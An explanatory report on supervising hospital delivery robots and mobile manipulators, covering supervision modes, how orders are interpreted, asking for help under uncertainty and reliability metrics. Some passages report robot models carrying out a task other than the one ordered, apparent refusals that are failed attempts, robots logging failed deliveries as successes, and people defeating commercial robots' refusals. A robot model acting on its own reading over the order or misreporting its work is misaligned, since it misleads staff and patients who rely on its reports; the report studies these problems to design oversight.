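# How much human supervision autonomous mobile robots need when workers give them a task and walk away

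## What it means to give a robot a task and walk away

An autonomous mobile robot is a wheeled or legged robot that finds its own way through a building without tracks or a driver. Factories, warehouses and hospitals use these robots mainly to carry things. Older guided vehicles stop when something blocks their path and wait for somebody to clear it, whereas an autonomous mobile robot senses the obstacle and drives around it, as Built In's *A Guide to Autonomous Mobile Robots (AMRs)* explains. A mobile manipulator is an autonomous mobile robot with one or more arms for handling objects, doors and buttons. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024) counts any ground robot that uses separate mechanisms to move and to handle things and could do manual work such as pushing, grasping or cutting. This includes humanoid robots and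 four-legged robots with an arm.

Makers increasingly promise that a worker can give these machines a task and leave. IO+'s *Commanding the future* (2026) reports a talk by Christian Schwaiger of the German robot maker KUKA about a two-armed wheeled robot. A worker tells it to move goods from a pallet to a shelf, and its software plans the steps. The design needs no operator on site; if the robot gets stuck in an aisle, a team elsewhere logs in and frees it. Cobot (2026), a Californian maker, goes further, announcing a second generation of its robot Proxie that identifies the work that needs doing and carries it out without a dispatcher. But the same announcement advertises a console on which operators follow every task in real time and can intervene.

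Giving a robot a task appeals to staff because it can save them a trip. At Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital that uses the delivery robot Moxi, a manager quoted in CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* no longer has to walk down through the building to find things for a patient. How much staff can ignore the robot after giving it a task depends a good deal on whether it has an arm.

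### What an arm changes

Many hospital robots only carry things. FoodService Director describes how one hospital uses the TUG, a robot without an arm. Kitchen staff load the meals on the first floor, the robot drives to a drop-off point on another floor, and colleagues meet it there and take the meals the rest of the way. Two people therefore handle every load, and either of them would probably notice a wrong tray or spilled soup. A robot arm that loads and unloads saves their labour but also removes these two informal checks.

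The arm adds mechanical problems because it has to touch objects, which a robot crossing a room tries to avoid. A grip that is too weak drops the object, and one that is too strong crushes it. Soft goods are harder to handle. Michigan Robotics' *Robotic Manipulation & Grasping* points out that clothes, ropes and fabrics change shape when handled, and hospitals use a lot of linen, bags and tubing. Stopping safely is also harder with an arm. A base that halts in a wide corridor is usually harmless, but an arm may stop with a heavy object raised, or lose its grip if the power fails.

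In 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, rated robots on fourteen tasks, using five grades from early research to production deployment. The three navigation tasks (transporting a person through a building, delivering food and manoeuvring underwater) had all reached at least pilot deployment. Of the eleven industrial and household tasks, which all involve handling objects, only picking and placing varied items in warehouses had reached that stage. Robots performed three of the others reasonably well in laboratories, but not the remaining seven.

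Navigation is commercially mature, but most manipulation outside controlled settings is not. Epoch AI attributes the gap to navigation's greater tolerance for error. A robot can cross a room successfully while 10 centimetres off course, but the same error would make it miss a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and skills learned in simulation carry over more reliably to real corridors than to real objects.

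Even the warehouse exception has limited relevance to hospitals, because neither robot behind that rating both travels freely and handles objects among bystanders. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm in a zone without people, and it calls for a human when it cannot handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads containers by itself, but only after an employee has brought it to the right place. The good ratings for navigation also call for caution. Epoch AI had no direct measurements of reliability for transport inside buildings, so it inferred reliability from the fact that hospitals and airports keep using the robots. Continued use is reasonable evidence that the robots are useful but weaker evidence that they manage alone, since a hospital may keep a robot that its porters have to help twice a shift.

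A mobile manipulator making a delivery combines a mature skill, driving, with an immature one, handling objects. In the 38 papers that Contreras and colleagues reviewed, even transport tasks run in sequence: the base drives to a position, the arm picks up the object, the base drives on, and the arm puts the object down. A site could therefore leave the robot alone in the corridor and keep a person near the pick-up and the handover.

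### Where "fire and forget" comes from

The term "fire-and-forget" comes from missile guidance, where it describes a missile that needs no further help after launch. Older weapons needed someone to stay and steer them, through a trailing wire or by keeping a laser on the target. That person was exposed and could do nothing else in the meantime. With a fire-and-forget missile, the crew enters the target before launch, fires and leaves.

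Giving a robot a task and walking away is an informal phrase with no settled technical meaning in robotics, but researchers have other terms for the idea. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", roughly how long it keeps working usefully while nobody attends to it. Crandall et al. (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, distinguish teleoperation, in which a person steers, from shared control, traded control and supervisory control. A robot that takes an order and drives off is under supervisory control, in which a person sets the goal and the machine works out the movements.

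Fire-and-forget delegation, in the informal robotics sense, means giving a robot a task and not watching it, expecting it to finish or report that it cannot. The expectation of a report is not part of the original military term, which describes missiles. If a hospital robot is stopped by a locked door, the hospital expects it to say so, and somebody has to be there to receive the message.

Delegation also involves more than giving an order. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which covers AI systems in general, defines "intelligent delegation" to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles, clear intent and some way to establish trust.

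A nurse can give a robot the authority to choose its route and grip, but people remain accountable for what it does because a robot cannot be. A worker who walks away without a colleague taking over that responsibility has left part of the job undone.

### Three kinds of supervision

Under continuous supervision, a person watches the robot throughout the task and can stop it at any moment. Under on-call supervision, nobody watches, but a named person responds when the robot sends a call for help, which is a message that it cannot continue or is unsure and needs a person to act. With after-the-fact checking, nobody watches or waits for calls, and a person later inspects all or a sample of the results or logs. A site can combine these methods. For example, staff could answer calls all day and inspect a sample of deliveries in the evening.

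The first two arrangements are established practice among remote robot operators. *Attune* (2026), a study of robot operators' attention, cites literature on mature deployments in which operators either monitor camera feeds continuously or respond to alerts. Contreras and colleagues' review describes an early form of the call for help, in which an excavator can request an operator's help when its probability of success falls.

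Checking work after it is done is more familiar from office software. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recommends that people who hand self-contained tasks to AI check the output selectively and take the work back if it is poor. It accepts that the person loses touch with the output as a result. That is a minor drawback when the output is a table of data, which somebody can correct the next morning. A robot's mistakes may be impossible to correct by then, so the advice applies to robots only for deliveries that can wait.

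*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a ten-level scale for dividing work between people and machines, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added that a machine can have different levels of automation for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a mobile manipulator might choose its own route but still need a person's approval before it opens a drawer.

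*Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) proposes a shorter scale of four levels, using the levels for self-driving cars as a reference. At level 1, a person sets the goal and the robot adjusts only its own state. Level 2 covers simple tasks and level 3 covers specialist tasks, both under continuous supervision. At level 4, the robot is as reliable as a human expert and consults people when its software determines that it should.

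| Supervision | What brings a person in | Nearest level of the ten | Level of supervised autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | The watcher sees something wrong | 6 (the computer allows time for a veto) or 7 (it acts, then always informs the person) | 2 and 3 |
| On-call | The robot sends a call for help | 9 (the computer informs the person only if it decides to) | 4 |
| After-the-fact | A planned inspection | 8 (the computer informs the person only if asked) | None |

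These kinds of supervision match the ten-level scale only loosely. On-call supervision ranks as more automated than after-the-fact checking, although most managers would consider it closer supervision. This is because the scale measures how much the machine decides, including whether to tell anyone, and not whether a person is standing by.

Li's ladder has a different weakness. It ties release from continuous supervision to expert-level reliability, which it defines but gives no way to test. It also fails to separate the difficulty of the task from the reliability of the robot. A robot that only carries linen may be dependable enough to leave alone long before it can do specialist work. Two of Li's remarks are more useful for planning supervision. He says that more dangerous operations call for more intense supervision, and he describes simple tasks as those whose results the robot can measure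 objectively, such as whether it has grasped an object. On-call supervision needs such results, since a robot that cannot measure its result has little basis for calling a person.

### What the worker takes for granted

A worker who gives a robot a task and walks away assumes that the goal in the robot's software matches what the worker wanted, that the robot will finish or stop safely, that a software check will detect and report any failure, and that nobody will be in danger in the meantime.

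Suppose a nurse on ward 4 East orders a box of antibiotic vials from the pharmacy for the ward's medicine locker, then goes back to a patient. Any one of the four assumptions can fail in this delivery while the other three hold.

The software may misread 4 East as 4 West. The robot then drives to the wrong ward without incident, but its code does not open the locker there, so it waits at the side of the corridor and calls for help. The only error was in understanding the order. If the locker had opened, the robot would have reported success, because its software would have checked the result against its own misreading of the order. That would have been a silent failure, a task that went wrong although the robot reported success or reported nothing.

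Or the robot understands the order and reaches the right locker, but a fault stops its arm with the box half over the edge of the shelf. The robot calls for help at once. Then its grip relaxes, and the vials smash on the floor of the empty room. The robot reported the fault promptly and hurt nobody, but it did not stop safely.

In another version, the arm lets go a few centimetres too early and the box slides down behind the locker. The robot parks out of the way and the record shows a completed delivery, so nobody knows the delivery failed until the next dose is due.

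Finally, a visitor may step back from the robot at a blind corner and fall, and the robot may still deliver the box to the right locker and report the delivery correctly. The task log shows nothing unusual because nothing in the task went wrong. Safety functions, such as stopping for a person, are meant to protect against this kind of harm. Engineers build them to a certified reliability and keep them separate from the task software.

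Someone watching throughout might prevent any of these outcomes if they reacted quickly and knew what the nurse had asked for. On-call supervision works well in the case of the wrong ward. It also brings someone to the stalled arm, though perhaps too late to save the vials, but it does nothing about the box behind the locker or the visitor's fall. Inspecting the locker later would reveal the missing box but not the fall. On-call supervision therefore depends almost entirely on the robot's ability to notice and report failure, and a site that chooses it needs separate evidence that bystanders are safe.

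The robot also needs somebody within walking distance, because a remote operator, a person off the floor who answers calls for help and may steer the robot, can drive it out of a corner but cannot sweep up glass. *Attune* notes that interventions are often physical, such as clearing an obstacle. An intervention here means any human action, on site or remote, that the robot needed to complete the task correctly. A porter moving a chair out of the robot's way counts if the robot would otherwise have stayed there.

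### An invented hospital fleet

An example shows how these categories add up over a day. Suppose a hospital runs ten mobile manipulators, each making 6 deliveries an hour for 20 hours a day. Of every 1,000 deliveries, 30 produce a call for help and 2 fail silently. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The fleet makes 10 × 6 × 20 = 1,200 deliveries a day. At 30 calls for help per 1,000 deliveries, there are 36 calls a day, or about one every 33 minutes of operation. At 2 silent failures per 1,000, there are 2.4 a day, or 876 a year if the robots run every day. The other 968 deliveries in every 1,000 end without either.

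At those rates, a person assigned to watch a single robot would rarely need to step in. The robot fails silently once in 500 deliveries on average, or once in a little over 83 hours. In that time it also calls for help about 15 times, or once every five and a half hours. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described this kind of work, in which automation leaves operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

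Checking deliveries afterward takes far less staff time but catches far fewer failures. If staff inspect one delivery in twenty, chosen at random, they make 60 inspections a day. Even an inspector who never overlooks a mistake would find only about one silent failure every eight days, out of roughly twenty that the fleet produced in that time.

Whoever plans the supervision also needs to know how serious the failures are and when they happen, which the averages don't show. A misplaced pillowcase and a missing antibiotic each count as one failure, so the hospital has to find out which deliveries the 2.4 silent failures affect. Problems in real buildings are also spread unevenly over the day. One broken lift could bring calls from several robots within minutes, followed by hours of quiet.

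## How a worker's request becomes what the robot does

A nurse who sends a robot on an errand knows much more about the errand than she puts into the order. "Take the infusion bag to ward 4B" leaves out which bag she means, whether it has to stay cold on the way, who on 4B should receive it and by when. An experienced porter would know these details or ask. The robot's software needs them too, and how many it gets depends on how the nurse gives the order. She might choose a fixed job on a screen, type or speak a sentence that a language model turns into a series of tested skills, or give the sentence to a neural network that moves the robot directly. Staff can check the most before the robot sets off if she uses the screen, and the least if she uses the neural network.

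### A fixed job chosen on a screen

When a worker picks a job on a kiosk or app, the request goes to a fleet manager, the software that assigns tasks to robots and tracks them. Open-RMF (the Robotics Middleware Framework) is an open-source fleet manager that can direct robots from several makers along with a building's doors and lifts. Each fleet or door connects through an adapter, a program that translates Open-RMF's standard commands into ones the device accepts. Before the first job, engineers mark walls, doors, traffic lanes and named places on a floor plan, so a worker can only send a robot to a place marked on that plan.

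*Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (2022) describes a trial by University of Tartu researchers in a working Estonian hospital. A TIAGo robot, made by PAL Robotics, carried blood samples from intensive care to the laboratory through two semi-automatic doors and along a narrow, busy hallway. A worker pressed a button on the robot's touchscreen to send the fleet manager a request with the pick-up and drop-off points. The robot left only after the worker, when prompted on the screen, pressed again to confirm that the samples were in the bin. At the laboratory, somebody took the samples out and pressed the button again, and the robot drove back.

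The robot delivered the samples and steered around people on the way. The Tartu researchers did not report the number of runs or the success rate, so the test shows that the method can work in a real hospital but not how often it does. They used one delivery robot in the hospital, so the test also provides little evidence about assigning jobs across a fleet. Some of the trouble came from the building's doors, which had no computer control. The team built motorised devices to open them, one of which swiped a key card, but the devices ran out of power and the card hung where anyone could take it. Laboratory staff also had to leave their room to unload the robot.

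People did all the handling in Tartu, so the software never had to know which samples to take. If an arm does the handling, some software has to identify them. In *Mobile manipulation and RMF*, RValner (2022) asked on the project's forum whether Open-RMF could direct an arm mounted on a robot. Another participant explained that a delivery request specifies a place and, separately, a "handler" that loads or unloads there. The handler can be the robot's own arm if engineers give it a unique name and write an adapter for it. But the request includes only the place and the handler, so the program that runs the arm must choose the right bag.

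Before the robot moves, the software can check that the destination exists, that a robot is free and that somebody has confirmed the load. It can't detect that a nurse pressed 4A when she meant 4B, because both are valid jobs. It also omits any requirement that the request form has no field for. If the hospital's form has no box for cold storage, the infusion bag travels warm even if the nurse fills in the form correctly.

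### A sentence turned into tested skills

A language model lets the nurse give the order in her own words. In the usual arrangement, which *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) describes, engineers give the robot a fixed set of skills, such as moving, turning and picking up. Each action applies a skill to an object, and the language model chooses a sequence of actions that should carry out the order. Separate control software then turns each action into movement. For the infusion bag, the plan might be to drive to the pharmacy, pick up the bag, drive to 4B and put the bag on the counter.

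Such a plan is easy to inspect. Ordinary software can reject a step that uses an unknown skill or puts down an object that the robot hasn't picked up. Engineers can test every skill in advance, and a person can read the whole plan in a few seconds. But a plan can pass all these checks and still be wrong. If there are three infusion bags on the pharmacy shelf, "pick up the bag" involves a guess about which one. The plan also has the robot put the bag on the counter instead of handing it to a nurse, and it omits the deadline because no skill required it.

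*CLARA* (2026) found that, without specific guidance, language models that process both pictures and text tended to overestimate how well they could interpret vague commands. The results were often far from what the user wanted. Clarifying questions brought them closer, but the experiments judged visual outcomes and did not involve robots working in real buildings.

### A sentence given straight to a neural network

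A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into robot movements. It can handle objects that nobody wrote a skill for, but it produces no list of steps that a nurse could read, so staff can check only the instruction before the arm moves.

A worker's instruction may not determine what the robot does. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They found that the image influenced four of the models more than the instruction did whenever the scene alone made the task clear. One model completed 96% of a set of simulated object-handling tasks without an instruction, compared with 99.2% with one. On a different set, in which the same scene could call for several tasks, its success rate fell from 98.8% to 12% without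 an instruction.

*LangForce* (2026) reached a similar result by training a model on pictures alone. That model nearly matched the full model on three sets of tasks where each scene had a single task, but where a scene allowed several, it scored only 9.8% while the full model scored 97.4%. A hospital could easily be misled if every trial run has one infusion bag in the same tray. The robot will appear to follow orders, and nobody will find out whether it does until a second bag appears.

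*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight models on simulated tabletop tasks that had been altered so the order didn't fit the scene. When the instruction named an object or destination that wasn't there, the models still completed the original, unaltered task 64.3% of the time on average. In the pharmacy, a worker might ask for a bag that is out of stock and get the one next to it. The simulation shows that a missing object doesn't reliably stop these models, but not how often this would happen with real bags.

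The table follows the nurse's order through each method.

| What the nurse left out | Fixed job on a screen | Language model with tested skills | Vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which bag | The person loading decides; an arm needs a product or shelf code | The planner picks one of the bags listed in the scene | The network may reach for the bag that its training favours |
| Cold on the way | Lost if the form has no field for it | Lost if the plan has no step for the cold box | No separate record of it exists |
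| Who receives it | The form names a place or device, not a person | "Put on the counter" replaces the handover | The movement ends when the arm lets go |
| By when | Kept only if the worker can set a priority or time | Lost unless the planner passes it to the fleet manager | The network produces movements, not a schedule |
| What staff can check first | Every field of the form | Every step of the plan | The sentence |

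Developers can restore some of the missing checks by placing another program in front of the network. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025), which covers 11 real-world tasks, uses one model to settle an ambiguous order through dialogue before a second model moves the arm. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey, describes a lighter method in which the model must first output where the target is relative to the robot. If that output is wrong, staff at least have a chance to notice.

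### Read-back, simulation and formal logic

The easiest check is a read-back, in which the robot displays or speaks the order as its software has interpreted it. The software must build this statement from its plan, because repeating the nurse's own words, "infusion bag to ward 4B", would only show that it had recorded them correctly. A useful read-back would be "500 ml saline, pharmacy shelf 3, to the counter in 4B, no cold box, no deadline". Because it includes the empty fields, the nurse can notice a missing cold box or deadline as well as a wrong shelf.

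A simulation can show a robot's planned movement more clearly than words can. For *Human-Supervised Semi-Autonomous Mobile Manipulators for Safely and Efficiently Executing Machine Tending Tasks*, Al-Hussaini, Thakar and colleagues (2020) built a mobile manipulator that fetches parts from factory machines. Its arm first scans the machine with a depth camera from several angles. The software combines the scans into a three-dimensional model and estimates how uncertain each region is from how much the scans differ. It then plans a movement and simulates it for an operator, who can approve it, add intermediate goals and ask for a new plan, or steer the robot manually where the model looks unreliable.

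Six volunteers from the researchers' laboratory used the system to retrieve a part from a 3D printer. They averaged 24 minutes on their first attempt, without training, and 18 on their second, compared with 14 for an expert. People with an engineering background can evidently learn the interface quickly. But the trial had no group working without the approval step, so it can't show how many collisions that step prevented or how much time it added.

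Fourteen minutes of expert attention for one part is also close to continuous supervision. A nurse couldn't spend that long on an infusion bag, and she couldn't tell from a simulation of the arm's path whether it was the right bag. Simulation makes more sense for a remote operator handling an unusual grasp next to expensive equipment.

Formal logic can check the conditions themselves. Temporal logic is a mathematical language for stating what must happen and in what order. An engineer could write the nurse's full order as

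F≤30 received(bag, 4B) ∧ (cold(bag) U received(bag, 4B))

The first part of the formula requires somebody on 4B to receive the bag within 30 minutes, and the second requires the bag to stay cold until then. Software can check the four-step plan above against this formula and reject it because no step keeps the bag cold.

The check proves that the plan meets the formula, but not that the formula matches what the nurse meant. Wang and colleagues point out that writing correct specifications takes considerable expertise and manual effort, which is why researchers turned to ordinary language. A language model can translate the nurse's sentence into logic, but it can leave out the cold storage. It seems safer for engineers to write one formula for each kind of delivery and let the nurse fill in the bag, the place and the time.

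### Asking a question when the order is unclear

All these checks take some of the worker's time on every order. A robot would take less if its software could tell which orders were unclear and ask only about those. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks, lists several ways to decide which orders to ask about. Developers can show a language model examples of when to ask, or have it ask whenever its two best guesses score almost equally. Neither method gives a site an estimate of how many misunderstandings will go undetected.

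Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores, however unreliable, into a shortlist that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes up to four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question over these options, and the probability it gives each one is that option's confidence score, f.

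To find out how far to trust those scores, the team needs a calibration set, a collection of N example orders for which a person has marked the correct option. Each example receives an error score of

κ = 1 − f(correct option)

so a high κ means that the model gave the correct option little confidence. The team then chooses a tolerable error rate, ε, and sorts the N error scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q̂ is the score at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new order, the shortlist contains every option with

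f ≥ 1 − q̂

If exactly one option passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the hospital has 19 example orders and tolerates an error rate of 10%. The threshold is then the eighteenth of the 19 error scores, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.70, an option needs a confidence of at least 0.30. For "take the infusion bag to ward 4B", the model gives 0.52 to the saline, 0.33 to the glucose, 0.10 to a third bag and 0.05 to something not listed. Saline and glucose both pass, so the robot asks the nurse which one she wants. If she had said "the saline bag", the saline might have scored 0.91 with nothing else above 0.04, and the robot would have left at once.

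The method guarantees that the shortlist contains the correct option with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This holds even with a poor language model, although the robot then has to ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to a weaker model in one test, the share of orders needing help rose from 67% to 86%, but the plans still met the target. For orders with several steps, they score each example by its worst step so that the guarantee covers the whole order. The basic guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. With 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, Ren and colleagues could be 99% sure that it held for the set they had collected.

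A test in an office kitchen gave a mobile manipulator deliberately ambiguous orders, such as putting "the bowl" in the microwave when one bowl was plastic and the other metal. With human help in 67% of trials, the robot had a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%. When it always followed the model's first choice, its plan was correct 62% of the time. Even with help, it completed the task in only 76% of trials, because a correct plan doesn't ensure a successful grasp.

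That gap shows one limit of the guarantee, which assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. It also assumes that the software's description of the scene includes all the relevant objects and that the person answers correctly. New orders must resemble the calibration orders, so a hospital that opens a children's ward or changes its supplier of infusion bags should calibrate again. The error rate is an average over all orders, so a robot could meet a 90% success target by getting all the linen orders right while failing on orders for a rare drug.

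The 85% target is a problem for a busy hospital, because the correct option could be missing from the shortlist for as many as 180 of the invented fleet's 1,200 daily deliveries. People would notice some of these errors when the robot asked them a question, but the robot would act on the others. Limiting errors to two per 1,000, the fleet's assumed rate of silent failures, would require ε = 0.002, and the formula then needs at least 499 calibration orders. With only 400, the formula gives position 401, which is beyond the end of the list, so no option can be excluded and the robot has to ask every time.

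### Newer methods for asking less often

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the number of questions by training the language model itself to produce shorter shortlists. They tested a small model in a simulated grid world with six possible actions. At a 95% target, the share of steps needing help fell from 12.7% with ordinary training to 9.7%, and the share of missions completed without a question rose from 41.2% to 49.8%.

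The results also show that questions become much more frequent as the target rises. The specially trained model finished 92.2% of missions without a question at an 85% target, but only 38.3% at 96%. The tests used a world of coloured balls and boxes, so the percentages won't carry over to a pharmacy, but the pattern probably will, because a stricter target always puts more options on the shortlist.

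Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped the assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their system generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each with a world model, a neural network trained to forecast what the cameras will show. A second model describes the predicted results in words, and a third compares the descriptions with the order. If one result fits, the robot acts. If several fit, it asks a question, and if none does, it asks a person to correct its movement by hand. The method therefore distinguishes an unclear order from a job the robot can't do, which matters because a nurse can fix only the unclear order.

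On a real tabletop arm, the questions raised success with ambiguous orders by about 15 percentage points over a version that didn't calibrate its confidence. The tests covered only a few tasks, with 40 test instructions each, and the guarantee depends on the descriptions matching what would really happen. This is still the most promising of these methods for vision-language-action models, because it gives staff a predicted result to check instead of only a sentence.

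*LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) uses conformal prediction to classify surgeons' requests as ambiguous, unambiguous or uncertain. The robot can then ask about any request not classified as unambiguous. The calibration set has only 40 requests, too few to support very low error rates.

A robot can resolve some uncertainty by looking instead of asking a question. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions*, built a system that responds to remarks such as "I'm thirsty" by exploring the room for cups and drinks. A hospital robot could find out which infusion bags are on the shelf by exploring, but not which patient needs one.

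### Who may give an order

Even a clear order can come from someone who isn't authorized to give it. With a kiosk, the hospital can require a login and show workers only the jobs that fit their role. Spoken orders bypass this check, since a microphone picks up visitors and patients as easily as nurses. The exposed key card in Tartu illustrates a related risk, because anyone who can direct a robot that opens doors and lockers gains some of its access.

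The fleet manager is the best place to check permission, because each order there has a named sender, item and destination, which ordinary software can compare with a list of permitted orders. The list might let nurses order medicines for their own ward and porters move linen anywhere. A language model shouldn't decide from the wording of a request whether the speaker is a nurse. Permission to stop the robot should extend to many more people. The Tartu researchers concluded that medical staff must be able to halt a robot and get it out of the way, and in an emergency nobody should need a login for that.

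### Whether robots refuse unsafe orders

An authorised nurse can also give a dangerous order by mistake. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether AI models recognise such orders. The researchers built it from hospital injury reports and from images recorded by robots and people at work, editing the images to add hazards. The model receives a situation and an instruction, such as leaving a kitchen with the stove on, and classifies the instruction as undesirable or not. The researchers compare its answers with human judgements.

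The best result was 84.3% agreement with human judgement, which a model reached with the help of a "constitution", a set of written rules placed before the question. Another model generated the rules from examples, and these did better than rules written by people. A hospital could add its own, for instance that a robot must never leave medicine in a corridor. But roughly one answer in six still differed from the human judgement, and the figure doesn't separate dangerous orders that the model accepted from harmless ones that it rejected. The benchmark also tests answers to questions rather than actions, so a model may correctly call an instruction undesirable while the network that moves the arm carries it out.

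Hou and colleagues studied how a robot arm moved when given impossible or contradictory orders, which were not necessarily dangerous. They found that a robot's failure to complete such an order is easy to mistake for refusal. They selected cases in which a model had completed the valid version of a task but not the invalid one. On average, the arm still made 59% to 74% of its usual approach towards the object, depending on the model, and its movements shrank by only 13% to 37%. In many of these runs, the arm had apparently tried to carry out the order and failed.

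Telling the models to check the order first didn't solve this. For two of the eight, the instruction cut completion of invalid tasks by 5.4 and 20.8 percentage points, but it cut success on valid tasks by 20.2 and 38.8 points, so these models had become less capable overall rather than more careful. People can also deliberately defeat trained or written refusals, and Sermanet and colleagues note that this has already happened with commercial robots. A hospital should therefore enforce firm limits, such as which lockers the robot may open, in separate software and treat the model's refusals as an additional safeguard.

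### When confirmation is worth the time

A manager could fairly object that checking every order the same way takes back the time the robot was supposed to save. For the invented fleet, a 15-second confirmation on each of 1,200 daily deliveries adds up to five hours of staff time. If the robots asked questions as often as the one in Ren and colleagues' kitchen test, staff would face 804 questions a day in addition to the 36 calls for help. A real hospital should see fewer questions, because the kitchen test used deliberately ambiguous orders.

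If a single delivery saves a nurse a five-minute walk, 15 seconds of confirmation takes up a twentieth of the time saved. A question that arrives after she has returned to a patient is worse, because it either pulls her away or goes to a remote operator, who can't know which bag she meant. The robot should therefore clarify the order while she is still at the screen, even if a few of its questions turn out to be unnecessary. But constant confirmation may teach people to press "yes" without reading, which would take the same time without catching any mistakes.

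Confirming an order is worthwhile when the chance of catching a mistake, multiplied by the harm the mistake would do, outweighs the time spent confirming. Suppose confirmation takes 15 seconds and catches one misunderstanding in every 500 orders. The hospital then spends 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours, for each mistake it prevents. That is too long for linen deliveries, since a pillowcase sent to the wrong ward takes somebody perhaps ten minutes to sort out. It is worthwhile for infusion bags, because giving one to the wrong patient could do harm that far outweighs two hours of work.

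Workers can order linen, meals and other repeated jobs from a fixed menu with no further check. Confirmation is worth the time for medicines, samples that staff can't take again, items that are easily mistaken for others, deliveries with a deadline and any order that is new to the site. If these make up a tenth of the fleet's deliveries, confirming them takes half an hour a day. For the infusion bag, the nurse would scan the product code, choose 4B, and see the cold storage, the recipient and the deadline on one screen before she walks away.

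## Testing whether the robot can be left alone

A delivery robot can fail even when a nurse's order is clear. Before the hospital lets her walk away, it needs to know how often the robot finishes without help and how often it fails without anyone noticing. Makers publish many reliability figures, but few cover both.

### Four measures of reliability

The success rate is the share of attempted tasks that end correctly. The intervention rate is the number of interventions per attempted task. Mean time between interventions is the robot's working hours divided by the number of interventions. The silent failure rate is the share of attempted tasks that fail silently.

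The invented fleet makes 1,000 deliveries in about 167 robot-hours, with 30 calls for help and 2 silent failures. In this example, every call leads to one successful intervention, and nobody helps a robot that hasn't called for help.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What somebody has to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate without help | 968 ÷ 1,000 | 96.8% | Every result, and all help given |
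| Success rate with help | 998 ÷ 1,000 | 99.8% | Every result |
| Intervention rate | 30 ÷ 1,000 | 3% | All help, whether or not the robot asked |
| Mean time between interventions | 167 hours ÷ 30 | 5.6 hours | All help, and hours spent working |
| Silent failure rate | 2 ÷ 1,000 | 0.2% | Every result, checked by someone other than the robot |

A salesperson could truthfully quote a success rate of 96.8% or 99.8%. The robots' own log might even support 100%. It lists 970 deliveries that ended without a call for help, and software that missed the two silent failures would count them all as successes. A buyer should ask whether the figure includes deliveries that people rescued, and who checked the results.

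The definition of success matters just as much. Dyna Robotics (2026), a company whose robot arms fold laundry, compared two versions of its software in real-world tests. Both completed 99.9% of their tasks, but the newer version met the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often. Even if the newer version met the standard every time, the older one did so at most about 65% of the time. At least a third of the older version's work was therefore unacceptable to the customer, though nearly all of it counted as complete. A hospital should write its own definition of success before the trial starts, for example that the right box is in the right locker, undamaged and on time.

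The robot's log includes only its calls for help, so reading it isn't enough to count interventions. If a porter lifts a fallen blanket out of the robot's path before it calls for help, the delivery will look unassisted in the log. Somebody has to follow the robots for at least part of a trial to find out how often this happens.

Mean time between interventions helps a manager plan staffing, but it's a poor way to compare robots. If the fleet drove at half the speed and needed help just as often per delivery, the mean would double to 11 hours. Counting the hours when robots are parked or charging would raise it further.

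A lower intervention rate can also leave the ward worse off. Suppose engineers cut the fleet's calls for help from 30 to 10 per 1,000 by letting the robots carry on when they are unsure. If a quarter of the 20 extra attempts go wrong unnoticed, silent failures rise from 2 to 7 per 1,000.

### How small errors compound

A delivery succeeds only if every step in it succeeds. Suppose the antibiotics delivery has eight steps: find the shelf, pick up the box, stow it, ride the lift, reach the ward, open the locker, put the box inside and close the door. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a failure in one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all eight succeed is

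0.99⁸ = 0.923

or 92.3%. About one delivery in 13 goes wrong. To reach 99% for the whole delivery, each step would need a success rate of

0.99^(1/8) = 0.9987

or about 99.87%. That is one failure in roughly 800 attempts, instead of one in 100. A video of an arm gripping boxes with 99% success therefore leaves a buyer a long way from a robot that makes 99% of its deliveries.

In a real building, the steps affect one another. For example, poor light might make the robot misread both the shelf and the locker. If all the failures fell on the same deliveries, 99% of deliveries would succeed, and if each fell on a different delivery, 92% would. Multiplying the steps' success rates gives a result near the bottom of that range, so it is a sensible assumption for planning.

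Retrying can make up much of the loss. If the robot detects a failed step and tries again with the same 99% chance of success, it fails that step only once in 10,000 times. With one retry available for each step, all eight steps succeed 99.92% of the time. But this works only if the robot detects the failure and the first attempt hasn't made a second one impossible, for example by letting a box slide out of reach behind the locker. The second attempt may also fail for the same reason as the first, such as glare on a label.

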